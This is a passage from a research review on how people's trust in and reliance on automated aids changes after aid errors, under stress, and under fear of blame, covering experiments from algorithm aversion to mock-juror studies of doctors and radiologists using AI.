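Telling people how often to expect mistakes may work in a similar way. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment with an automated target recognition system, reports that people trusted the system more when they knew its false-alarm rate. If someone weighs a stated reliability of 90% as heavily as 100 cases they have seen themselves, one more mistake lowers their estimate only from 90% to 89%.

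Trust also depends on whether the aid fails on easy or difficult cases. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an aid for detecting targets. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they could have used its help, and their overall performance suffered. In a second experiment, false alarms on easy trials had much the same effect as misses.

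This reaction makes sense if the same cases are difficult for people and machines. A colleague who can't spot a tank in an open field is unlikely to spot one under camouflage. But a program may find a case hard for reasons a person doesn't notice, such as an unusual camera angle, and still do well on cases that people get wrong. So a mistake on a case that people find easy is poor evidence about the program's accuracy on cases they find hard.

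The size of a fault also affects trust. In a 1992 experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant, which Spain describes, Lee and Moray made one pump malfunction occasionally over 60 trials. People lost more trust after larger faults, and their trust took time to return after severe ones.

### Whether people forgive humans more easily

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err. In their first experiment, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own, and only some saw how the model had performed before choosing.

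About two-thirds of those who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Seeing it perform made people less willing to use it, even though its errors were smaller than their own. Dzindolet and colleagues' studies showed the same pattern, with people starting with a good opinion of the program and losing it through experience.

Later work suggests that the aversion has limits. In 2018, the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants usually had no chance to see the algorithm make a mistake, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding of aversion.

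A finding from Ross (2008) is harder to reconcile with algorithm aversion. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, participants searched a simulated office building with help from teammates they believed were either humans or robots. After a teammate made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendation if they thought it was human than if they thought it was a robot.

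The two experiments made different comparisons, though. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between a model and themselves, while Ross compared robot and human teammates. People may excuse their own mistakes most readily, a robot's less readily and another person's least.

Ross also found that one aid's mistakes can affect trust in another. When participants worked with one good aid and one poor one, the poor aid changed how reliable they thought the good one was and how much they relied on it. The size and direction of this effect depended on whether they thought the aids were humans, similar robots or dissimilar robots.

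Dropping an aid can be the right choice. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below about 70–75%. A person who abandons such an aid after an error may be right to do so, even if they reacted too strongly to that error.

### False alarms and misses

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). Spain reports considerable evidence that false alarms damage trust more than misses do, and that the two errors tend to change different kinds of behaviour. False alarms make people respond less when the alarm sounds, while misses make them less willing to take its silence as a sign that all is well.

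False alarms may do more damage than misses partly because people see more of them. Suppose an alarm checks 1,000 cases, 10 of which contain a real fault. It detects 9 of the faults but also sounds in 50 of the 990 cases with no fault. It's right in 949 cases, or about 95%. But only 9 of its 59 alarms are real, so an operator who looks up only when it sounds will find it wrong about 85% of the time. The operator may not notice the one missed fault unless it causes visible trouble.

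An operator who responds slowly to this alarm may have a fairly accurate idea of how often it is right when it sounds. Someone who looks only at the overall figure of 95%, which measures something different, would call the slow response disuse.

Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, varied error type, reliability and risk in one experiment. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a warning system. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for half of them and mostly misses for the other half. Everyone used both a 90% reliable version and a 60% reliable version. Half the participants worked under high risk and half under low risk.

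Reliability affected how people responded to warnings only if the system was prone to false alarms, and how they behaved when it was silent only if it was prone to misses. This supports the idea that after an alarm errs, people change the behaviour that the error bears on, rather than simply becoming more or less willing to use the alarm.

Risk mattered in a less direct way. Aspects of trust helped to explain the link between the system's errors and people's behaviour, but only in the high-risk group. People with more at stake may have acted more on their opinion of the system. A visible error would then be more damaging in dangerous work, even if danger didn't change how much trust the error destroyed. However, each group had only 44 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

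False alarms don't always reduce trust more than misses do. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found no difference in trust between systems with high and low false-alarm rates that were equally reliable overall. Madhavan and colleagues also found similar effects for the two errors. An average trust rating may be a poor way to detect a difference, because someone who ignores an alarm but fully trusts its silence could give the same rating as someone who does the reverse.

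False alarms and misses also have different consequences for people under pressure. Checking a false alarm takes time, so a busy operator has a reason to stop responding to a system that often raises them. A miss does no harm at first but can end in disaster, so an operator who fears an accident has a reason to stop assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds.

### When people can't tell that the aid was wrong

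An aid's mistakes can lower trust only if people notice them. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked participants to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. On each of 300 trials, participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation and answered again. Over the trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of 10 points.

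The researchers recruited 139 people online and analysed data from 80, leaving out those whose first answers were so inaccurate that they had probably not engaged with the task. Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten trials, and their ratings hardly changed in either group, although the aid went from useless to perfect or the other way round.

Reliance did follow the aid's reliability. When people disagreed with the aid, the rate at which they switched to its answer rose by about 2 percentage points per block in one group and fell by about 3 points in the other. Neither trend was clearly significant alone (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05), but the two differed from each other (p < 0.001). Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust.

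Such a change could happen even if people learned nothing about the aid. Suppose they get 75% of cases right alone, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's. When the aid is perfect, it disagrees with them only when they are wrong. When it is right half the time, they are the ones who are right in 75% of the disagreements. People are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so suppose they switch in 50% of disagreements when their first answer was wrong and in 30% when it was right. The overall switch rate is then:

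- 50% with the perfect aid
- (0.25 × 50%) + (0.75 × 30%) = 35% with the aid that is right half the time.

Reliance differs by 15 percentage points, about as much as in the experiment, although nobody has changed their opinion of the aid. This would explain why the trust ratings stayed flat. Holland and colleagues suspect that people lacked the feedback to judge their own performance, and without it they would also have had trouble recognising the aid's mistakes.

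People who get no feedback may judge the aid by whether its answer fits what they can see. In a simulated patrol, 118 students worked with a robot that reported whether each of 24 street scenes was safe or threatening. Some scenes had new buildings and mostly calm people, while others had broken windows, smoke, suspicious packages and angry crowds. The students never found out whether the robot was right.

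Participants' trust was about 4 on a five-point scale when the robot's verdict matched the scene, for example when it reported a threat in a street with many signs of danger. Trust fell to about 2.5 when the two conflicted. The level of danger had only a small effect on trust overall and mainly changed which verdict people were willing to believe.

The robot called only one highly dangerous scene safe and only one calm scene threatening, so the estimates for these sharpest conflicts are fragile. Something peculiar to either scene could have affected the ratings. The pattern is sensible if the visible signs are good evidence, but it means people would distrust a robot most when it had detected something they couldn't see.

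The students felt more anxious in the more dangerous scenes, with average ratings of 1.59 in the safest and 2.63 in the most dangerous. But students who were more anxious overall didn't trust the robot noticeably more or less (r = −0.03). Shirase also found no clear relationship between emotion and trust, in that case trust in an X-ray aid. However, nobody in the patrol was in any real danger.

### Danger and failure in an automated car

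In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) measured trust while the danger and the failures were happening. They put 40 people in a simulator of a car that drives itself on a motorway but may need the driver to take over. Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes and could watch YouTube videos on a tablet while the car was in control. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times per drive.

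The first drive was in sunny weather with a highly reliable car. In the second, high-risk drive, rain was heavy, visibility was poor, and half of each participant's payment apparently depended on how well they drove. The car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
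| Time looking at the tablet, not the road | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were significant and large. They are consistent with threat lowering both trust and reliance, which Ebinger and colleagues interpret as an appropriate response to risk, but the swerves make it hard to tell whether drivers were responding to the threat or to the car's steering. A car that drifts towards the next lane seems to have faulty steering, even if it never leaves its own lane. Drivers who saw this four times had a reason to trust the car less in any weather.

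Everyone also made the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their result, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. That argument is reasonable, but it only addresses bias from the order of the drives. Separating the effects of the swerves, the rain and the money would require drives with each of them alone.

In the third drive, the car failed more seriously. It twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either near the start of the drive or near the end. Trust fell by an average of 31% among the 20 drivers who experienced the failure early and 35% among the 20 who experienced it late. The difference was not significant (p = 0.63).

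The car failed twice early on, leaving its lane each time. Drivers' trust began to rise again within ten seconds of the end of the second failure and recovered fully within minutes, before the drive ended. Drivers also watched the road more when the car failed, then returned to their videos.

This differs from the lasting disuse in the opening illustration, perhaps partly because the drivers could see the car working again. A driver who has taken over the steering still knows that the car can drive and can easily hand control back, whereas someone who stops consulting a diagnostic program gets no reminder that it works. The researchers also told the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, which might have limited how much the early drives affected the later ones.

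Trust fell by a similar amount after early and late failures. This is a small problem for the idea that people count successes and failures, because the car's longer record of success should have made the late failure reduce trust less. But the late failure came only about 17 kilometres after the early one, or roughly eight minutes at motorway speed. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall 12 percentage points smaller after the late failure to one 19 points larger, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of timing in either direction.

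The third drive had no rain and no threat to the drivers' pay. Ebinger and colleagues therefore measured the effect of danger combined with slight swerves, and the effect of a serious failure, but they did not test whether a serious failure lowers trust more when people are in danger.

### Whether stress makes people learn faster from a mistake

The studies of aid errors mostly tested calm people, so evidence about how stress changes reactions to errors has to come from other research. Some of that research supports McGuire and Bernkopf's argument that stressed people learn poorly from feedback, so they may keep relying on a failing aid.

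An experiment that Starcke and colleagues published in 2008 is a common source for this view. They told 20 people to expect to give a public speech and compared them with 20 who had no speech to give. Everyone played a dice game with safe and risky bets. The stressed group made worse bets, and people with a larger rise in cortisol tended to do worse.

The game is an imperfect test of learning because players knew the rules and could work out the odds of each bet before the first throw. Someone could play badly because they didn't learn from their losses or because they never thought about the odds. Only a failure to learn would give us reason to expect stressed people to be slow to notice that an aid has become unreliable.

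Better evidence comes from tasks in which the best choice changes without warning. Paret and Bublatzky (2020) asked people to choose repeatedly between two options, while a background colour signalled when they might receive a small electric shock. Under threat of shock, people more often kept choosing an option after it had stopped being the better one. An operator who behaved this way would keep following an aid after it broke down.

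Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, found a different result with a different kind of threat. In the experiment, 100 people tried to escape a virtual reality building by choosing one of three doors in each of 120 rooms. One door opened 70% of the time and the other two 30% of the time, and the best door changed after every 30 rooms. Each person did this once in an ordinary building and once in a building they believed was collapsing, with darkness and frightening sounds.

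Laycock then estimated how strongly each result changed people's expectations. The model he used works like this:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't. The learning rate, α, is the share of the surprise that people add to their estimate. It ranges from 0, where they learn nothing, to 1, where they believe only the latest result. Laycock had predicted a lower learning rate under threat but found a higher one, 0.59 compared with 0.51. People in the collapsing building also chose the option with the highest estimate more consistently.

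For an aid, a higher learning rate means that people lose trust faster after an error and regain it faster when the aid is right. The table shows what the model would predict for someone who thinks an aid is 90% reliable, then sees it make one mistake and get the next two cases right.

| | No threat (α = 0.51) | Threat (α = 0.59) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 90% | 90% |
| After the mistake | 44% | 37% |
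| After one correct answer | 73% | 74% |
| After two correct answers | 87% | 89% |

The person under threat thinks worse of the aid immediately after the mistake than someone not under threat, but slightly better of it after the next correct answer. Whether an experiment finds that threat makes people less forgiving could therefore depend on which of these two points it measures trust at. The percentages are not realistic estimates for a real aid, because the learning rates come from a game in which doors often failed to open and the best door kept changing. Most people would not halve their opinion of a good aid after one mistake.

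### Why Laycock's result may not predict faster withdrawal

The difference in learning rates is also less certain than the test on each person's estimated rate suggests (p < 0.001). Those estimates come from a model that pulls individuals towards the group average, which can make a difference look more consistent than it is. At the group level, the model gave a 92% probability that the learning rate was higher under threat, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

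Most people also found the task very hard. Someone who picked doors at random would open about 52 of the 120, because the average chance of success is (70 + 30 + 30) ÷ 3, or 43%, while someone who always picked the best door would open 84. Participants opened an average of 53.7 under threat and 54.2 without it. These scores are so close to guessing that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show whether threat helps or harms people who have learned the task well.

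An earlier experiment in the same thesis raises a more specific doubt. People played a gambling game in either a threatening or an ordinary virtual building. The options with the most attractive short-term rewards were worse in the long run. People under threat took longer to improve and finished with lower scores. Laycock estimated separately how much people learned from gains and from losses. Learning from gains was much stronger under threat (0.28 compared with 0.08), but learning from losses was only slightly stronger (0.05 compared with 0.03), a difference that could easily have been zero.

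An aid's mistake is more like a loss than a gain. If threat makes people learn faster only from gains, a frightened user would react to an error no more strongly than a calm user, but would regain trust faster when the aid next got something right. The door experiment can't settle this, because its model used the same learning rate for doors that opened and doors that didn't.

Laycock suggests that the results differ from Paret and Bublatzky's because the threat related differently to the task. In their study, the electric shock had nothing to do with which option people chose, so the threat was a distraction. In the collapsing building, people had to open doors to escape, so they could learn about the danger from each result. People may ignore feedback when a threat distracts them from the task but pay close attention to it when it could save them.

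If this is right, people's response to an aid's mistakes depends mainly on whether those mistakes bear on the danger. A pilot in fog should react strongly to an error in the terrain warning system, because the aircraft's safety depends on it. A pilot worried about a cabin fire might barely notice an error in the fuel calculator. The staged fire seems to count against this account, since people followed the robot towards the back exit even though it had earlier made mistakes in finding the way. But they had seen those mistakes before the alarm, when nothing depended on them.

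Laycock's simulations show that a high learning rate helps when the best option has changed and feedback is clear, but can do harm over longer periods when feedback is noisy. The user sees the same mistake whether an aid that has always been right nine times out of ten has erred by chance or has just broken down. A fast learner will drop the aid for no good reason in the first case, but will be the first to stop following it in the second.

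### Noticing a mistake and reacting to it

Stress could also change how many mistakes people notice, separately from how strongly they react to each one. Suppose an aid gets 90 cases right and 10 wrong. A calm person notices 8 of the mistakes and counts each one twice, while a stressed person notices only 4 but counts each one four times, so both count 16 failures. If both also remember all 90 successes, each estimates the aid's reliability at 90 ÷ 106, or 85%. A researcher who asked only for that estimate would find no effect of stress, even though stress had halved the number of mistakes noticed and doubled how much each one counted.

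Whether pressure makes people notice more or fewer of an aid's mistakes probably depends on the type of pressure. People short of time check less, so they should miss more mistakes. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study watched the road more in the rain, so they were better placed to see the car make a mistake.

To measure the reaction separately, researchers would have to show calm and stressed people the same unmistakable error, then keep showing them the aid's answers whether or not they still followed it. They would also need to ask about trust right after the error and again after several correct answers, because stress could affect the fall and the recovery differently. In the driving experiment, the fall in trust had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting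 a 10-point difference in the fall between calm and stressed drivers.

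## Who is blamed when a decision goes wrong

Suppose a program recommends a drug that helps 90 of every 100 patients instead of one that helps 70. A doctor follows this good advice, but her patient is one of the ten the drug doesn't help. What she does with the next recommendation depends partly on whether she blames the program, herself or bad luck.

Whether an operator relies on a program depends partly on whom she expects other people to blame if the next decision goes wrong. She may be sure that the program is right and still override it, because she would have to defend the decision at an inquiry. Most research deals with either blame for a past failure or fear of blame for a future one, but one can make an operator rely on the program more while the other makes her rely on it less.

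### Blaming the aid, oneself or bad luck

Gao and Lee's formula subtracts self-confidence from trust, so the difference can depend heavily on whether the doctor blames the automation or herself. Suppose she starts with a trust of 8 out of 10 and a self-confidence of 7, a difference of 1. If a bad result takes three points off her trust because she blames the automation, the difference falls to −2. If she blames herself and loses three points of self-confidence instead, it rises to 4.

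| She blames | Trust | Self-confidence | Preference for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| The program | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Herself | 8 | 4 | +4 |

Bad luck is the only correct answer here. If she blames the program and gives her next 100 patients the other drug, treatment will fail for about 30 of them instead of 10.

Psychologists have long reported a self-serving bias, in which people credit themselves for good outcomes and blame outside causes for bad ones. A user with this bias would take credit for shared successes and blame the aid for shared failures, so their trust in the aid could fall even if it performed well. Telling people why a program might err, as Dzindolet and colleagues did, may protect trust partly by giving them something else to blame.

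### What one memory experiment found

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every decision instead of once at the end. They showed 75 adults a set of 150 pictures, then gave them 40 memory trials, each pairing a picture they had seen with a new one. In each trial, participants chose the picture they thought they had seen, saw an aid's recommendation and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Because there were only two pictures, they could also tell from the feedback whether the aid had been right. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

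| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

The aid's own performance affected trust most, and its errors lowered trust more than its successes raised it, but the final result also mattered. When people had started with the right answer and the aid gave wrong advice, their trust in it fell 5.0 points if they followed the advice and 3.7 if they ignored it (p = 0.01). Yang, Schemanske and Searle call this outcome bias, judging a decision by its result instead of its quality.

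A difference of 1.3 points is small, but the least reliable aid made 12 errors, and 12 such differences would add up to about 16 points. The cause of the difference is less certain because participants chose whether to follow the aid. Those who ignored it may already have trusted it less, leaving them less trust to lose. Those who followed it had also given up a right answer on its advice, which gave them a reason to be annoyed besides the result itself.

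After right advice, the outcome made no significant difference to trust (1.6 against 1.9 points, p = 0.29). Yang, Schemanske and Searle suggest that self-serving bias may explain this, because people gave the aid too little credit for rescuing them. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and they didn't ask participants about blame or credit. It also fits poorly with their finding that right advice raised trust more when it corrected people's mistakes than when it agreed with their right answers (1.9 against 1.2 points, p < 0.001), since people protecting their self-esteem would have had more reason to play down a correction.

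The experiment also couldn't reproduce the doctor's case. In a memory test, correct advice leads to a wrong answer only if the person rejects it, and then the fault is clearly their own. When this happened, trust in the aid rose by 1.6 points. In medicine, people can follow good advice and still get a bad result, so they have a much better excuse to blame the aid. To learn how blaming a machine affects later trust, researchers would have to design a task where good advice sometimes fails by chance, and ask people after each failure what caused it.

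### Having to justify the decision

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it. This could reduce automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking at the evidence. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

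Both errors are easy to produce. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a monitoring aid. The aid failed to report six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave wrong instructions six other times, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the researchers had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

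Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable one, but not if they were accountable. In both experiments, accountability seems to have helped people avoid an aid's mistakes, which is different from making them use it less.

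Professionals may respond less to being told that they are accountable. In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, accountability instructions had no significant effect on performance. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives at work, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots might be more likely to do both.

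Accountability can also increase cooperation with a machine. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people manage resources alongside an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed afterwards about their decisions, while Wilkins told the others that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which probably describes the same experiment, reports that the accountable group shared more resources with the partner. People who think nobody is recording their results may not try very hard, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of accountability.

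These results could be compatible if accountable people try to do what their audience would approve of. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability improves judgement most when people learn of it before deciding and don't know what the audience thinks. They then have to prepare for any objection. If they know the audience's views, they can just give it what it wants. *“Do the Right Thing”*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it wasn't the most accurate. On this account, an operator whose manager believes in the new system would follow it more when accountable, and one whose manager distrusts it would follow it less.

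### Whether people can share blame with a program

People can use another person's advice as information, and also as an excuse if the decision goes wrong. If they can't blame a program in the same way, people worried about their reputation may prefer a human adviser even when the program is just as accurate.

*Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) studied perceived responsibility in imagined medical and financial decisions. Participants considered human advisers more responsible than algorithms, and those who saw the human adviser as more responsible were more likely to choose the human. Some participants read a disclaimer that the adviser bore no responsibility. This lowered the perceived responsibility of human advisers but not of algorithms, perhaps because people already thought algorithms had little responsibility. Participants rated the advisers' responsibility before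 choosing, which may have made them think about blame, and bad choices had no real consequences.

The experiment in *Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2023) gave real managers an explicit way to avoid blame. Managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland had to forecast sales of walking frames. Each received a forecast attributed to either a marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. All received the same forecast, which the researchers had made deliberately poor by using a method that lags behind a growing market. Managers who missed the true figure by more than 10% would have to write a justification. But in half the groups, those who left the forecast unchanged were exempt, however wrong it was.

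| | Average adjustment, no excuse available | Average adjustment, excuse available |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers changed the expert's bad forecast about half as much when they could blame the expert as when they could not. Being able to blame the AI made no such difference, even though the rules excused managers who followed its forecast. Managers who felt more comfortable interacting with the AI adjusted its forecast less than those who felt uncomfortable (4.48% against 6.85%). Aschauer and colleagues take this to mean that people will share blame with a machine that seems socially competent.

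The evidence that managers treated the two advisers differently is borderline (p = 0.059), and the groups may not have been comparable. Only 143 of the 225 managers passed the comprehension questions. That left 43 and 44 in the groups without an excuse, but 23 and 33 in the groups with one. If each group started with an equal share of about 56 managers, the group that could blame the expert lost more than half its members. The managers who remained may have been unusually careful readers. The average adjustment is also an imprecise measure of blame-shifting, because managers lost the excuse if they changed the forecast even slightly.

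Outsiders may hold people less responsible for a decision made with AI than those people expect. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that advice from AI made its users seem less responsible for a racially biased decision. But Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?* describes a study in which managers felt less able to share the blame when they worked with an AI than when they worked with a human colleague, though only if the decision broke an ethical norm. If managers underestimate how far an AI would protect them from blame, they may override it without even benefiting themselves.

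### How jurors judge doctors who override AI

Doctors have particular reason to think about blame, because a bad outcome can lead to a lawsuit. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview study in psychiatry, quotes one physician on a patient's suicide after a doctor had trusted the AI: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." Fear of blame should make doctors less likely to rely on AI, although a doctor who overrides it may also have to explain why.

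*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge, as jurors would, a doctor who had received advice from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts.

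| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The second figure for German physicians appears in the paper as 60.07, but the reported confidence intervals fit 6.07.)

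In the 2020 averages, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if the AI had advised against it (5.77 − 4.55). The AI's support also added 1.22 points for a doctor who gave the unusual dose (5.09 − 3.87). Giving the standard dose rather than the unusual one added only 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. Agreement with the AI therefore raised scores more than following standard practice did, although legal scholars had expected standard practice to matter most.

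By 2023, the two effects among US adults had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29. Rejecting advice to give the standard dose still got the lowest rating in every sample, though German adults rated it barely lower than accepting advice to give the unusual dose. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent in all three newer samples. A frightened doctor who went by these ratings would accept standard advice but would have little guidance on unusual advice.

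The participants may have shown outcome bias themselves. The patient always came to harm, so the doctor had either accepted AI advice that turned out badly or rejected what proved to be the better option. Some participants may have penalised the doctor for ignoring advice that looked right only in hindsight. All of them also read a short scenario, without the rival experts and group deliberation of a real trial.

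Ratings given after harm also leave out how often harm occurs. Suppose following a particular recommendation harms 10% of patients, and jurors would hold the doctor liable in 40% of those cases. Overriding it harms 5%, but jurors would hold the doctor liable in 70% of those cases. The doctor's overall risk of being held liable is 4% for following (0.10 × 0.40) and 3.5% for overriding (0.05 × 0.70). A doctor who knows the advice is bad can therefore be less likely to be held liable by overriding it, even if jurors are harder on doctors who override.

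The risk of disagreeing with AI is clearer in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the percentages of jurors who sided with the patient.

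| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors did not blame the radiologist significantly less when an AI had also missed the problem, unless they learned how often its all-clears were wrong. They blamed the radiologist much more when the AI had found the problem. Fear of blame should therefore make radiologists reluctant to dismiss an AI's warning but no more willing to accept its all-clear. This could encourage them to act on false alarms, which lead to unnecessary tests but are less likely than missed problems to end in a lawsuit. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports the view of a researcher on a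 follow-up study that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with AI.

That follow-up suggests another defence, which is to read the scan twice. Its 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist whose patient suffered irreversible brain damage. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Jurors may excuse a wrong decision more easily if they can see that the doctor took care over it. A doctor who knew this would protect herself by checking more, whatever she decided.

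### When fear of blame favours following and when it favours overriding

A little arithmetic shows how fear of blame could work in both directions. Suppose a person and an aid disagree, one of them must be right, and the person puts the aid's chance of being right at *p*. Let F be the blame for being wrong after following the aid, and O the blame for being wrong after overriding it. Someone who cares only about blame expects to suffer (1 − p) × F by following and p × O by overriding, so they should follow when:

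p > F ÷ (F + O)

If wrongly following the aid and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, the threshold for following it is 50%, and the person backs whichever answer is more likely to be right. Where the aid is the accepted standard, wrongly overriding it might bring twice the blame. The threshold then falls to 33%, so the person should sometimes follow an aid they think is probably wrong. Where people are held responsible for trusting a machine, wrongly following it might bring twice the blame, and the threshold rises to 67%.

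*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts still hold the clinician responsible for the final decision, but that clinicians may become liable for ignoring AI once using it is part of standard care.

Most people also care about the harm itself, which is equally bad whoever was responsible. If C is the weight they give it, the threshold becomes:

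(C + F) ÷ (2C + F + O)

Suppose C is 3, and stress makes people worry three times as much about blame without changing how much they care about the harm.

| | Threshold when calm | Threshold when worried |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding brings more blame (F = 1, O = 2) | 44% | 40% |
| Following brings more blame (F = 2, O = 1) | 56% | 60% |

In a hospital that blames doctors more for overriding the aid than for following it, a doctor who thinks the aid has a 42% chance of being right would override it when calm and follow it when worried. In a hospital that blames doctors more for following the aid, a doctor who thinks it has a 58% chance of being right would follow it when calm and override it when worried. The same stress would increase reliance on the aid in the first hospital and reduce it in the second.

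No experiment appears to have varied stress and blame together, so this role for blame is an inference from studies that varied only blame. Aschauer and colleagues varied whether managers had an excuse, but all the managers faced the same threat of having to justify a bad forecast. Highly stressed people seemed more willing to take an AI's advice in the study about a group's supplies, but that study didn't vary who would be held responsible for the choice.

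Accountability and stress are hard to separate. Accountability experiments expose people to the judgement of others, as the Trier Social Stress Test does, so some accountable participants may have been stressed. Without a measure of stress, such as cortisol, an experimenter can't tell whether they checked the automated aid more because of stress or in spite of it.

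## Whether the prospect of losing changes reliance

Besides being blamed for a wrong decision, someone can lose money, equipment or a patient. Most people dislike losing something more than they like gaining the same thing, which psychologists call loss aversion. Since people under threat are usually thinking about what they might lose, loss aversion seems likely to affect how much they rely on an automated aid. But in many experiments on AI advice, it shouldn't affect whose answer people choose.

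### What prospect theory predicts

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a starting point rather than by how much they end up with. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe a curve that converts outcomes into subjective value and is concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains.

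The steeper slope for losses is called loss aversion. The other two features mean that a second $20 matters less than the first, whether a person is winning or losing. People therefore tend to take a sure gain instead of gambling for a larger one, but to gamble when they might avoid a sure loss. In the best-known demonstration, people choose between two responses to a deadly disease, one with a certain result and one that is a gamble. Many more choose the gamble when researchers describe the results as lives lost than when they describe the same results as lives saved.

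### When the aid and the user face the same payoffs

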